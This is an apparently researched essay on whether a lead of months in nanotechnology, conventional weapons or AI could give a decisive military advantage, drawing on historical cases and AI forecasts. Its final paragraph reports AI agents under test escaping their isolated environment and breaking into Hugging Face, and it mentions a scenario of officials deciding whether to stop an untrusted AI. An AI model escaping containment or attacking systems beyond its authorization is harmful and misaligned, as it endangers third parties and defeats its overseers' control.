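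He thought nuclear weapons might do that. A country that can still destroy its attacker's cities does not need to match the attacker's drones. Gubrud pointed out that radiation would probably damage molecular machines, especially early ones. The new factories could also make nuclear weapons, possibly millions of them.

But he also saw ways around deterrence. A state might dig deep shelters for its whole population in a matter of days, build interceptors in almost any number, and send insect-sized devices to disable enemy missiles in their silos. He wrote that large arsenals ought to deter any attack likely to provoke their use, yet he concluded that deterrence would eventually become obsolete. These claims are consistent only if the defensive technology matures well after the factories do. Until then, a nuclear power that was a month behind would have lost a conventional contest but could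 still deter its rival with nuclear weapons.

### Where the doubling stops

No factory can keep doubling for long. Even if Anissimov's 10-kilogram machine copied itself once a day instead of every 15 hours, it would become about ten million tonnes of machines in a month. Two more weeks would bring the total to more than 160 billion tonnes, more raw material than the world economy extracts in a year. Gubrud expected the race to slow when each side began to run out of matter and energy, possibly within hours.

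A limit of this kind caps the leader's advantage and lets the follower catch up. Suppose each side starts with 1,000 tonnes of factories, doubles them every week, and has only enough material and power for a million tonnes, but the follower starts 30 days later.

| Day | Leader (tonnes) | Follower (tonnes) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 19,500 | 1,000 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 380,000 | 19,500 | 19.5 |
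| 70 | 1,000,000 | 52,500 | 19 |
| 84 | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The leader reaches its limit at about day 70, and the follower catches up 30 days later. The leader has at least a five-to-one advantage from about day 16 to about day 83, a period more than twice as long as its head start. It therefore has plenty of time to use its advantage before the limit eventually removes it.

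With a doubling time of one day, the leader would reach its limit on day 10, before its rival had begun. The ratio would peak at 1,000 to one instead of a billion to one, and the follower would catch up ten days after starting. The leader would keep an advantage of at least five to one for about 35 days. Faster doubling therefore makes the advantage larger, though in this example it also makes it shorter.

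The equal limits are an assumption, and if the follower's territory could support twice as many factories, the follower would end up two to one ahead despite its late start. Better machines would also help the follower. In the weekly example, if its factories doubled every four days, it would draw level on day 70, just as the leader ran out of room. Gubrud thought exactly matched technology was unrealistic. He expected the rivalry to continue after supplies ran short, with each side improving its weapons and trying to seize more material from the oceans and space.

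### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Treder and Chris Phoenix ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American think tank that spent the following decade trying to interest governments in these risks. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix had very little doubt that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. He listed an unstable arms race among the dangers. In the conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix warned of "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war", but conceded that nobody knew how long development would take.

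Their argument resembled Gubrud's but emphasized factories more than particular weapons. Treder's IEET essay *Systems of Mass Disruption* calls the means of production potentially the most disruptive part of a future arsenal, because advances in the other parts would have limited effect without it. Treder also believed that mutual dependence through trade had helped prevent a third world war, and worried that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to stay on good terms. Trade is a weak safeguard, though, since Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being among each other's best customers.

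While Open Philanthropy was preparing its review, Phoenix said that a factory able to copy itself in a day "could yield a billion factories in a month" (GiveWell, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, 2014). He thought that one nation with a sufficient lead might gain a decisive military advantage from such growth, and that fear of this could cause an arms race or a pre-emptive strike.

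That remark is the closest any of these writers came to saying that a month could decide a contest. Phoenix did not say how long a sufficient lead would be, and neither he, Gubrud nor Treder estimated the total time from a tested prototype to a force in the field. Gubrud's day and Treder's "overnight" were estimates of production time, so concluding that deployment would take weeks requires assuming that the other steps are also quick.

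They had some reasons to think so. Gubrud imagined autonomous weapons, which would remove most of the need for training. He also noted that advanced AI could automate factories without any molecular machinery, an argument that later writers developed into forecasts of robot factories. Phoenix pointed out that a government could design its weapons before the first nanofactory existed. But a design made years in advance would still need testing on real hardware, and if the first trials revealed a fault, fast factories would mostly help produce a corrected version sooner. Commanders would also not know how a million small machines would behave against an enemy with a million of its own, however quickly the machines were made.

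Phoenix was also more worried than Gubrud about deterrence. He thought attacking with such weapons would be much easier than defending against them, and that the variety of attacks and defences would change too quickly for anyone to calculate whether retaliation was certain. A nation might therefore wreck a rival's technical base, or impose very intrusive surveillance, to stop the rival from getting the technology. *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* predicts a very quick war if only one side has nanofactories and a long one, possibly with billions of casualties, if both do. On that view, the lead matters most when the rival has nothing comparable, as in the first weeks of the worked examples above.

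The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about whether a lead could build up unseen. They thought a close observer of the field would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities unless a government developed them in secret. Phoenix believed a secret project could succeed in as little as ten years, and that people might not notice any scientists missing, because the government could hire competent people who were not famous. By 2014 he had reversed his earlier position and preferred open development by hobbyists and academics, which he expected to be more gradual and less likely to give one country a dangerous lead.

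### Smalley's objection

The argument for deployment within weeks depends on whether anyone can build the factories. The best-known skeptic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In a 2001 article he argued that a machine could not assemble things atom by atom, because the fingers it needed to control each atom would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduces an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley on this question.

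Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to one another without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of cells that build proteins) already did precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it weakened Drexler's case. The enzymes we know about work in water and cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler's machines could therefore build little more than "the meat and bone of biology" if they used enzymes, and would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had demonstrated if they worked without water.

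Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Mechanical conveyors would bring molecules together, as water and random motion do in a cell, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but rarely the one the designer wanted, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

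Smalley and Drexler both had interests in the debate beyond the chemistry. Smalley campaigned for public funding of nanotechnology and thought frightening speculation threatened that funding. Drexler wanted an engineering programme to pursue his own proposal, and told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop it would be "unilateral disarmament". Drexler's warning may be right if the technology works, but it is not evidence that it will.

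Some bacteria copy themselves in well under an hour, so molecular machinery can reproduce quickly. But bacteria do this in water with soft materials, and nobody has shown that a machine that makes engines or explosives could match that speed.

### Reviews that settled little

The US National Academies examined molecular manufacturing in 2006 at Congress's request. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. They judged that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. They recommended funding experiments.

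Speed sets the factories' doubling time, and the force ratio is extremely sensitive to that time. If the factories took a month to double instead of a week, a 30-day lead would give a force ratio of two to one instead of about twenty to one. The reviewers' uncertainty therefore affects a central premise of the military argument, even for someone confident that the machines will eventually work.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004. They reported finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though they gave the question only a page or two. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. He saw no clear way to get from the soft, water-based molecular machines that chemists can begin to make to the hard, dry machines of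 Drexler's design, but he did not think anyone could rule it out. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, expected the method to work for only a limited range of materials.

A nanofactory that could make only a limited range of things could still make useful products without setting off the kind of arms race Gubrud feared, because the number of factories can double only as fast as the supply of their scarcest part allows. RepRap, an open-source project begun in 2005, designed a 3D printer to print all its own plastic parts, but a complete copy also needs motors and electronics from ordinary suppliers. Similarly, if a nanofactory could make all but one of its own components, the number of nanofactories could grow only as fast as conventional plants made that component. Phoenix himself thought that the need for special materials could especially delay exponential manufacturing.

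### The forecasts and the technology in 2026

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, studied less speculative military uses. In 2006 he listed 30 areas in which armed forces might apply nanotechnology, including small sensors, small missiles and metal-free firearms, and roughly estimated when each would arrive. When he checked the list in 2017, about a third of his estimates had turned out roughly right, and he postponed the rest by five to ten years. Most of the American military work was still at the research stage, although defence had received around 30% of the national nanotechnology budget until 2008.

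Altmann was grading his own forecasts. Few of the 30 areas needed anything like a nanofactory, so their slow arrival is weak evidence of how fast a nanofactory would produce weapons once somebody had one. But it makes it harder to believe that rivals could know in advance who would be first, since forecasting errors of five to ten years are much larger than a lead of a month.

Forecasts for molecular manufacturing itself have been less accurate. Phoenix gave about 2013 as an early date for a nanofactory, and Anissimov expected engineers to know enough to build one by 2020. Both dates passed without a nanofactory. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanofactory, or any general-purpose machine that copies itself from simple chemicals in the way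 Drexler described. Chemists have made various simple artificial molecular machines and can fold DNA into chosen shapes.

*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports rough guesses by the researcher Ben Snodin. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at between 20 and 70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4 or 5%, though he stressed that the second figure was unstable. He also estimated that, as of 2022, strategy for the technology was getting about one person's full-time work worldwide. Automated research might bring the date forward, though by then the automation would itself have changed a great deal. 80,000 Hours thinks there would very likely be warning signs, such as companies forming to develop the technology commercially.

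## 1991–2025: Why armed forces adopt new weapons slowly

Gubrud and Treder based their arguments on how fast a factory might one day work. Political scientists have studied how armed forces adopted existing weapons, and several concluded that production was seldom the main obstacle.

### Aircraft carriers and the capacity to adopt

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls his explanation adoption-capacity theory. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a short account of his 2010 book, a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Expensive innovations that require little organisational change will spread mainly among rich countries, while cheap ones that disrupt established habits will spread mainly among newer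 groups. Horowitz's example of the second kind is suicide bombing, which older organisations such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt.

Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation. Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918, and the United States and Japan followed in 1922. This gave Britain a lead of about three and a half years, which it had lost by 1941. The Royal Air Force had taken over the navy's aircraft in 1918 and kept control of them until the late 1930s, so few senior naval officers knew much about flying. The American navy kept its own aviators and let them experiment. In an exercise in January 1929, the carrier Saratoga left the main fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal. British biplanes from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in November 1940, but a year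 later Japan sent six carriers and about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

A carrier's crew has to launch, land, refuel and rearm dozens of aircraft on a short deck, and a navy learns this mainly by doing it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, notes that the Soviet Union had the money and the naval experts but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull in 1998 and commissioned it as the Liaoning in 2012, but described it as ready for combat only in late 2016 because the crew and pilots needed another four years.

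Adoption-capacity theory is better at explaining who adopts an innovation than how many months they take. It also implies that a cheap weapon that fits into existing units should spread quickly, as radar-jamming foil did in 1943. The slow spread of aircraft carriers is therefore weak evidence about how fast small drones or software will spread.

### Electricity took decades

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2021), argue that most theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow inventions such as the aircraft carrier. They focus on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which are used throughout an economy. In their account, these technologies affect military power broadly but late, and often indirectly, by making civilian industry more productive. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most.

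The electrification of American factories shows why the effects of a new technology come late. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Owners had arranged their machines around shafts and belts driven by one steam engine, and they gained little by replacing the engine with one large motor. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the buildings to suit.

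Navies were also slow to adopt electrical technology. The American navy installed electric lighting on USS Trenton in 1883. Over the next two decades, navies added searchlights, electric ammunition hoists and motors to turn gun turrets. A Japanese scout ship reported the approaching Russian fleet by radio before the battle of Tsushima in 1905, and radar followed in the 1930s. A one-month lead in electrical engineering would have been worth almost nothing in 1883, because nobody had yet worked out most of its military uses.

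But once a country has the industry, it can develop a particular weapon much faster. American scientists took the proximity fuze from first work to combat in 29 months because American companies already made radio valves in huge numbers. Ding and Dafoe's argument applies to the whole change a technology brings, but the first dangerous application may arrive long before that change is complete.

### Copying has become harder

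Germany had an equivalent of Dreadnought in service 34 months after Britain did. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli compare this with China's struggle to match American fighter aircraft. They conclude that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. This challenges the "advantage of backwardness", the common assumption that a country can catch up cheaply by using research that others have paid for.

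Complexity makes copying harder partly because a copy that is nearly right may be useless. In a follow-up article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They name engines and flight software as areas where Chinese industry lagged. Complex weapons also depend on knowledge that is hard to steal. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Spies can steal drawings, but much of what engineers know is held in memory and practised skill.

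Complexity also slows the country that is ahead. The prototype of the American F-22 stealth fighter flew in September 1990, and the aircraft entered service in December 2005. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. The American lead shrank from about 20 years at first flight to about 12 at entry into service, because the United States took 15 years to get from first flight to service and China took about six. The early J-20, however, relied on Russian engines and was probably the weaker aircraft.

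These findings only partly support the view that short leads do not matter. They suggest that the leader will need years to exploit a new weapon, but also that its lead may last for years, because the follower cannot simply copy it. But difficulty in copying would not hold back a rival that tests an equivalent weapon only a month later. No country could copy a modern fighter in a month, so the rival must have developed its weapon in parallel.

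The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticises Gilli and Gilli for neglecting export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. If complexity were enough to stop copying, governments would have less need for export controls. China has also made progress since 2019. By the end of 2024 it had probably built more J-20s than the United States had F-22s, and it was test-flying two new combat aircraft.

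### Tactics against equipment

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of land warfare, argued that how an army fights usually matters more than its weapons. His argument would hold even if deployment took no time. Since about 1900, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy any force that moves in the open. Armies survive by using cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy with their own fire, and coordinating infantry, armour and artillery. New weapons do relatively little harm to an army that does this well, but can ruin one that does it badly.

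In March 1918 the German army broke through British trench lines with almost no tanks, largely because of better tactics. In July 1944 Britain attacked near Caen with heavy bombers and more than 1,000 tanks, and gained about seven miles against a deep German defence.

Biddle also studied a tank battle of 26 February 1991, in which American cavalry destroyed Iraqi Republican Guard units and lost very little. The Iraqis had put tanks behind piles of loose sand, which did not stop shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their outposts gave no useful warning. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis corrected these mistakes or the Americans lacked their newest equipment. The one-sided result therefore depended on both Iraqi errors and American technology.

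If Biddle is right, a force that receives a new weapon a month early gains little until it has learned to fight with it, and a skilled opponent can limit the damage in the meantime. But his theory covers conventional battles on land, where an army can dig in against better tanks. No tactics would have protected a city from an atomic bomb, and radar-jamming foil had its greatest effect on its first night, before either side had much experience with it.

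### Twelve years to a first capability

GAO reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's major programmes now take just over 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. That average seems to cover only programmes that have a delivery date but have not yet delivered, because the average for all 60 programmes with known dates is about 11.4 years.

The wait for new weapons seems to be getting longer. Liberty Nation's *Pentagon Ponderously Slow to Field Weapons* quotes an earlier GAO assessment in which programmes that had not yet delivered were scheduled to take more than 10 years to do so. Some of the increase comes from changes in which programmes are counted, since the average can rise when a quick programme leaves the list or a slow one joins.

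The current average is probably too low. It leaves out fifteen major programmes whose delivery dates are unreported or classified, some of which are drawing up new schedules because of long delays. Eight programmes kept their delivery dates but postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production. Cancelled programmes also don't count as long delays, because they never deliver. The Army spent over seven years developing the M-10 Booker combat vehicle before cancelling it. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites, and its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

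GAO blames much of the delay on how the Pentagon manages development. Officials fix detailed requirements years in advance, and engineers then work through a long sequence of milestones to meet them. The Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, for example, entered a programme meant to be rapid without a list of the new technologies it depended on. The Army made that list seven years later and found that several of the technologies were immature.

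### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It binds more than 170 countries, including Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Each country reviews its own weapons. Article 36 sets no deadline and does not require countries to publish the results, so a government in a hurry can do a quick review, thorough or not.

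The United States has an additional process for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The policy dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, allows such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval, but not the ordinary legal review, when the military need is urgent.

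The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15. According to Breaking Defense, it added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. The added guidance may have shortened the lag, because a developer who knows which approvals a weapon needs can prepare for them early.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October.

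CSIS wants the definition to cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as drones and missiles. The Pentagon would then have to decide which software updates need a new review, and a bad decision could make a short update cycle long. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put the requirement for human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027. If the requirement became law, the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting its own directive.

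### A bomb in two weeks

Early in the 1991 Gulf War, American planners learned that some Iraqi bunkers had survived direct hits from their best penetrating bomb. Engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida proposed a longer, heavier bomb, which became the GBU-28. *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster* (Kopp, 2005) gives the main dates.

| Date in 1991 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 25 January | Air Force asks the Army for old gun barrels |
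| 13–14 February | Commanders approve the design |
| 16 February | First two bomb casings leave for Eglin |
| 20 February | First guidance units leave for Eglin |
| 24 February | Only test drop |
| 26 February | Rocket-sled test against concrete |
| 27 February | Two bombs dropped in combat |

The bomb reached combat about two weeks after approval and three days after a successful drop. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives 28 days for development and deployment, presumably because it counts from late January.

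Making a strong enough casing would normally have taken much longer. A former Army officer at Lockheed remembered that the Army had a stock of old howitzer barrels made of nearly the right steel. Machinists working around the clock bored them out and fitted nose cones from the production line of an existing bomb. Texas Instruments adapted the guidance unit of another bomb. Its engineers did a week of wind-tunnel tests, although a full set could have taken two years. Workers at Eglin spent 37 hours pouring molten explosive from buckets into the first live casing.

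American bombs usually get about 30 test drops before deployment, but the GBU-28 had one, and officials left the paperwork until later. Of the two bombs dropped in combat, one missed and the other hit a bunker near Baghdad. Two drops were too few to show whether the miss was bad luck or a fault that more testing would have found. In the months after the war, the Air Force finished the tests, Texas Instruments developed and certified proper guidance software, and the stock of bombs grew.

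Kopp mentions a theory that the bombing hastened the ceasefire the next day. But by then the coalition had already driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and it was President George H. W. Bush who announced the ceasefire. The GBU-28 shows that a weapon can be first used within days of a test, but using two bombs is far short of full deployment.

### Thousands of vehicles in two years

The mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) that the United States sent to Iraq from 2007 are a better test, because thousands of them reached soldiers. Their high, V-shaped hulls deflected explosions from below. By July 2008, improvised bombs had caused about 75% of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO. The Pentagon started the MRAP programme in February 2007 and made the vehicles its top acquisition priority in May.

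The first MRAP vehicle reached the field in April 2007, and the Pentagon announced the 10,000th in Iraq on 20 February 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009). By then the Pentagon had trained more than 22,000 people to operate them. DefenceTalk's *Defense Acquisitions*, which reprints GAO's testimony to Congress, counts 9,121 deliveries by May 2008. By July 2009 factories had made 16,204 vehicles and 13,848 were in the field, so about one in seven had been built but not yet fielded, even with top priority.

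SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) points out that South Africa had already developed the basic technology for MRAPs, so American companies only had to adapt a vehicle, not invent one. The Pentagon bought from several manufacturers at once and placed large orders before it had finished testing. Some companies bought steel with their own money before they had orders. Production funding came to about $22.7 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per vehicle.

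The Pentagon reported in 2008 that casualty rates in attacks were 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armoured Humvees. But the MRAPs it had bought so quickly were heavy and awkward on narrow Afghan roads, so in June 2009 it ordered a lighter version, which began to arrive there about four months later.

MRAPs were a defence against roadside bombs, and Iraqi insurgents were not building any themselves. Still, the simple model of a short lead gives some idea of how much a one-month lead would have mattered in an arms race at this pace. The United States took about 22 months to go from fielding its first MRAP to having 10,000 in Iraq. If the build-up had been steady, a rival following the same schedule one month later would never have trailed by more than about 4.5% of that force.

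### Physical and chosen delays

Marine commanders in Iraq formally asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, two years before the programme began. The 10,000th vehicle reached Iraq four years after the request. For roughly half that time, officials chose not to make the vehicles a priority, partly because they expected armoured Humvees to be good enough. Expanding factories, carrying the vehicles to Iraq by sea and air, and training drivers took the other two years.

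Making and delivering the GBU-28 required much less time. Engineers needed days to machine the casings and pour the explosive, and the flight to Saudi Arabia took 17 hours. Skipping tests accounted for most of the time saved. If the Air Force had wanted thousands of reliable bombs, it would have run out of the old gun barrels used for the casings and would have had to find out why one of the first two bombs missed.

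The Pentagon has tried to cut administrative delays for weapons that shoot down drones. On 28 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that calls for legal reviews within about 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. It also aims to cut the approval time for operating tested systems from months to days or weeks, as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports. Military services may not repeat a safety review for the same equipment and use unless a change creates a new risk. If these targets are realistic, much of the earlier delay was unnecessary. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that the memorandum counts a delivery as a success only once operators have the training and permission to use the equipment.

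The Pentagon's plans for larger systems are much slower. It noted in its acquisition strategy of November 2025 that it had no properly funded route for delivering a connected set of sensors, software and weapons within 24 months of a request, even with commercial products. According to GAO, the strategy proposes to explore such a route. Delivery in two years would be much faster than in 12, but a one-month lead would still be small compared with two years.

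Governments cannot remove every chosen delay at once. MRAP makers got steel and parts quickly because their programme had priority over others, and the Pentagon could not have given priority to all 75 major programmes. Skipping tests is also risky, and people remember a success like the GBU-28 more easily than a failure like the Army's headsets.

Delays that a government chooses to impose also make its speed hard for rivals to predict. Foreign analysts can estimate how long it takes to build a shipyard or train a pilot, but they cannot know how long a government will keep requiring 30 test drops. A cautious planner would have to allow for a rival waiving such rules in a crisis, much as the Admiralty assumed in 1909 that Germany would use all its shipbuilding capacity.

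## 2014–2026: The claim that a lead of months in AI would be decisive

Gubrud had seen advanced AI as another way to automate factories. From 2014, writers on AI made the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable AI system could itself give its owner a decisive lead.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that improves until it far exceeds people in almost every field, and asked whether the project that built it could take over the world before anyone else caught up. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits him with the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to do this. That is a higher standard than the decisive advantage discussed so far, which requires only the power to disarm or coerce a rival.

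Bostrom compared six earlier technology races: atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, satellites, human spaceflight, ICBMs, and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap between first and second ranged from 23 days, between Yuri Gagarin's flight and Alan Shepard's in 1961, to about five years for the multiple warheads. A lead of that size in AI would matter most if AI advanced from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the leader would finish before the runner-up had begun. If that advance took decades, several projects would be making it at the same time, and if it took months, either outcome would be possible.

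Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion of this chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. One reader offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a few hundred men with better technology could defeat an empire. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which the defenders had no immunity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

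### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even fairly gradual progress could produce a decisive lead. He thought that after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same superiority. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

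Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021) that in making this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, like a lead in ideas, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing public research, also pushes both cars along, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks.

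By his numbers, much depends on secrecy. Suppose a project starts three years ahead but would need a 30-year lead at the normal pace of progress.

| Pace of progress | Lead needed | Lead if every project keeps all its ideas secret | Lead if the leader's stock of secret ideas stays the same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 3 years | 3.6 months |
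| 100 times faster | 3.6 months | 3 years | 11 days |

If all research is secret, a three-year lead becomes enough when progress is ten times faster than normal, but if the leader's stock of secrets does not grow, it always has a tenth of what it needs, however fast everyone moves. Real projects fall between these extremes. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public work, and concluded that its lead in time would still shrink dramatically.

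He kept part of the idea. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead, though he offered no data for that figure. He also reported that Christiano thought a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, in less and less time as progress accelerated.

### From years to "mere months"

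The best-known version of the claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that after a rapid jump in AI capability "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Most of his argument concerns longer leads. He expected superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He estimated that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead technologically, and wrote that it had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. But Biddle's simulations of one battle in that war suggest that Iraqi mistakes, as well as American equipment, contributed to results like these.

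At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of ordinary progress, slightly less than Britain's lead in dreadnoughts, so such compression does not by itself make a few months decisive. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also relies on AI systems doing AI research. If they can, a few months might separate a system of roughly human ability from one well beyond it. He thought the first such systems might be decisive even before anyone deployed them widely, through hacking that shut down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threatened its leaders, or new biological weapons. Of these, only hacking would not require making and delivering something physical.

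Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect automated AI research to widen any gap, so that whoever automates it first keeps the lead permanently. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage. It also quotes a pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in 2023, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. By October 2026 no company had gained such a lead, though the period covered by the prediction has not ended.

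Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, American officials must decide whether to stop using an AI they no longer trust when a Chinese project is about two months behind. In a later interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discusses a way to avoid that choice. Under the plan, "AI 2040", the United States and China would show each other their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

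According to Pruet and colleagues, the two sides in this debate disagree about whether AI improves smoothly or in abrupt jumps. If it improves smoothly as developers spend more on it, a country that is slightly behind stays slightly behind. A small lead can be decisive only if there are abrupt jumps. They also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity and ordinary elsewhere. Such AI might make a short lead valuable for one kind of operation without giving general superiority.

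### Better designs and robot factories

An AI lead might produce military power by speeding up weapons research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of discovery compressed into a decade, and notes that the century from 1925 to 2025 brought jet aircraft, radar, satellite reconnaissance and the atomic bomb. Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing. If AI made it advance ten times faster from 2030, then even before the last of the twelve Columbia submarines first deployed, the science could be 50 years beyond what planners expect at the end of the submarines' service life.

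Nobody knows whether AI will speed up science that much. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that better predictions from wrong theories could slow science. But even a breakthrough in sensing would produce only a design. If building the sensors and placing them across an ocean took three years, a rival one month behind in research would be about one month behind in a three-year project. Rapid discovery also makes it harder to decide when to stop improving a design and start production.

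Factories that robots build and run would shorten that stage. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, describes how such factories might develop. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together build copies of themselves about once a year. This estimate assumes current physical technology but AI that does all the thinking. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as in Drexler's proposal.

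If the number of robot factories doubles every year, the formula used earlier for molecular manufacturing gives the leader about 6% more factories for a one-month lead, 19% more for three months, and four times as many for two years. Robot factories would therefore support Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of years much better than his claim about months. A month would matter greatly only in Hadshar and Davidson's last stage, and by then a government would have had years to see the industrial growth and respond.

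### A weapon that needs no factory

Cyber weapons are the strongest counterexample to the claim that deployment is always slow, because once an AI model can break into a network, its owner can run thousands of copies at once. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having decided to deploy them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

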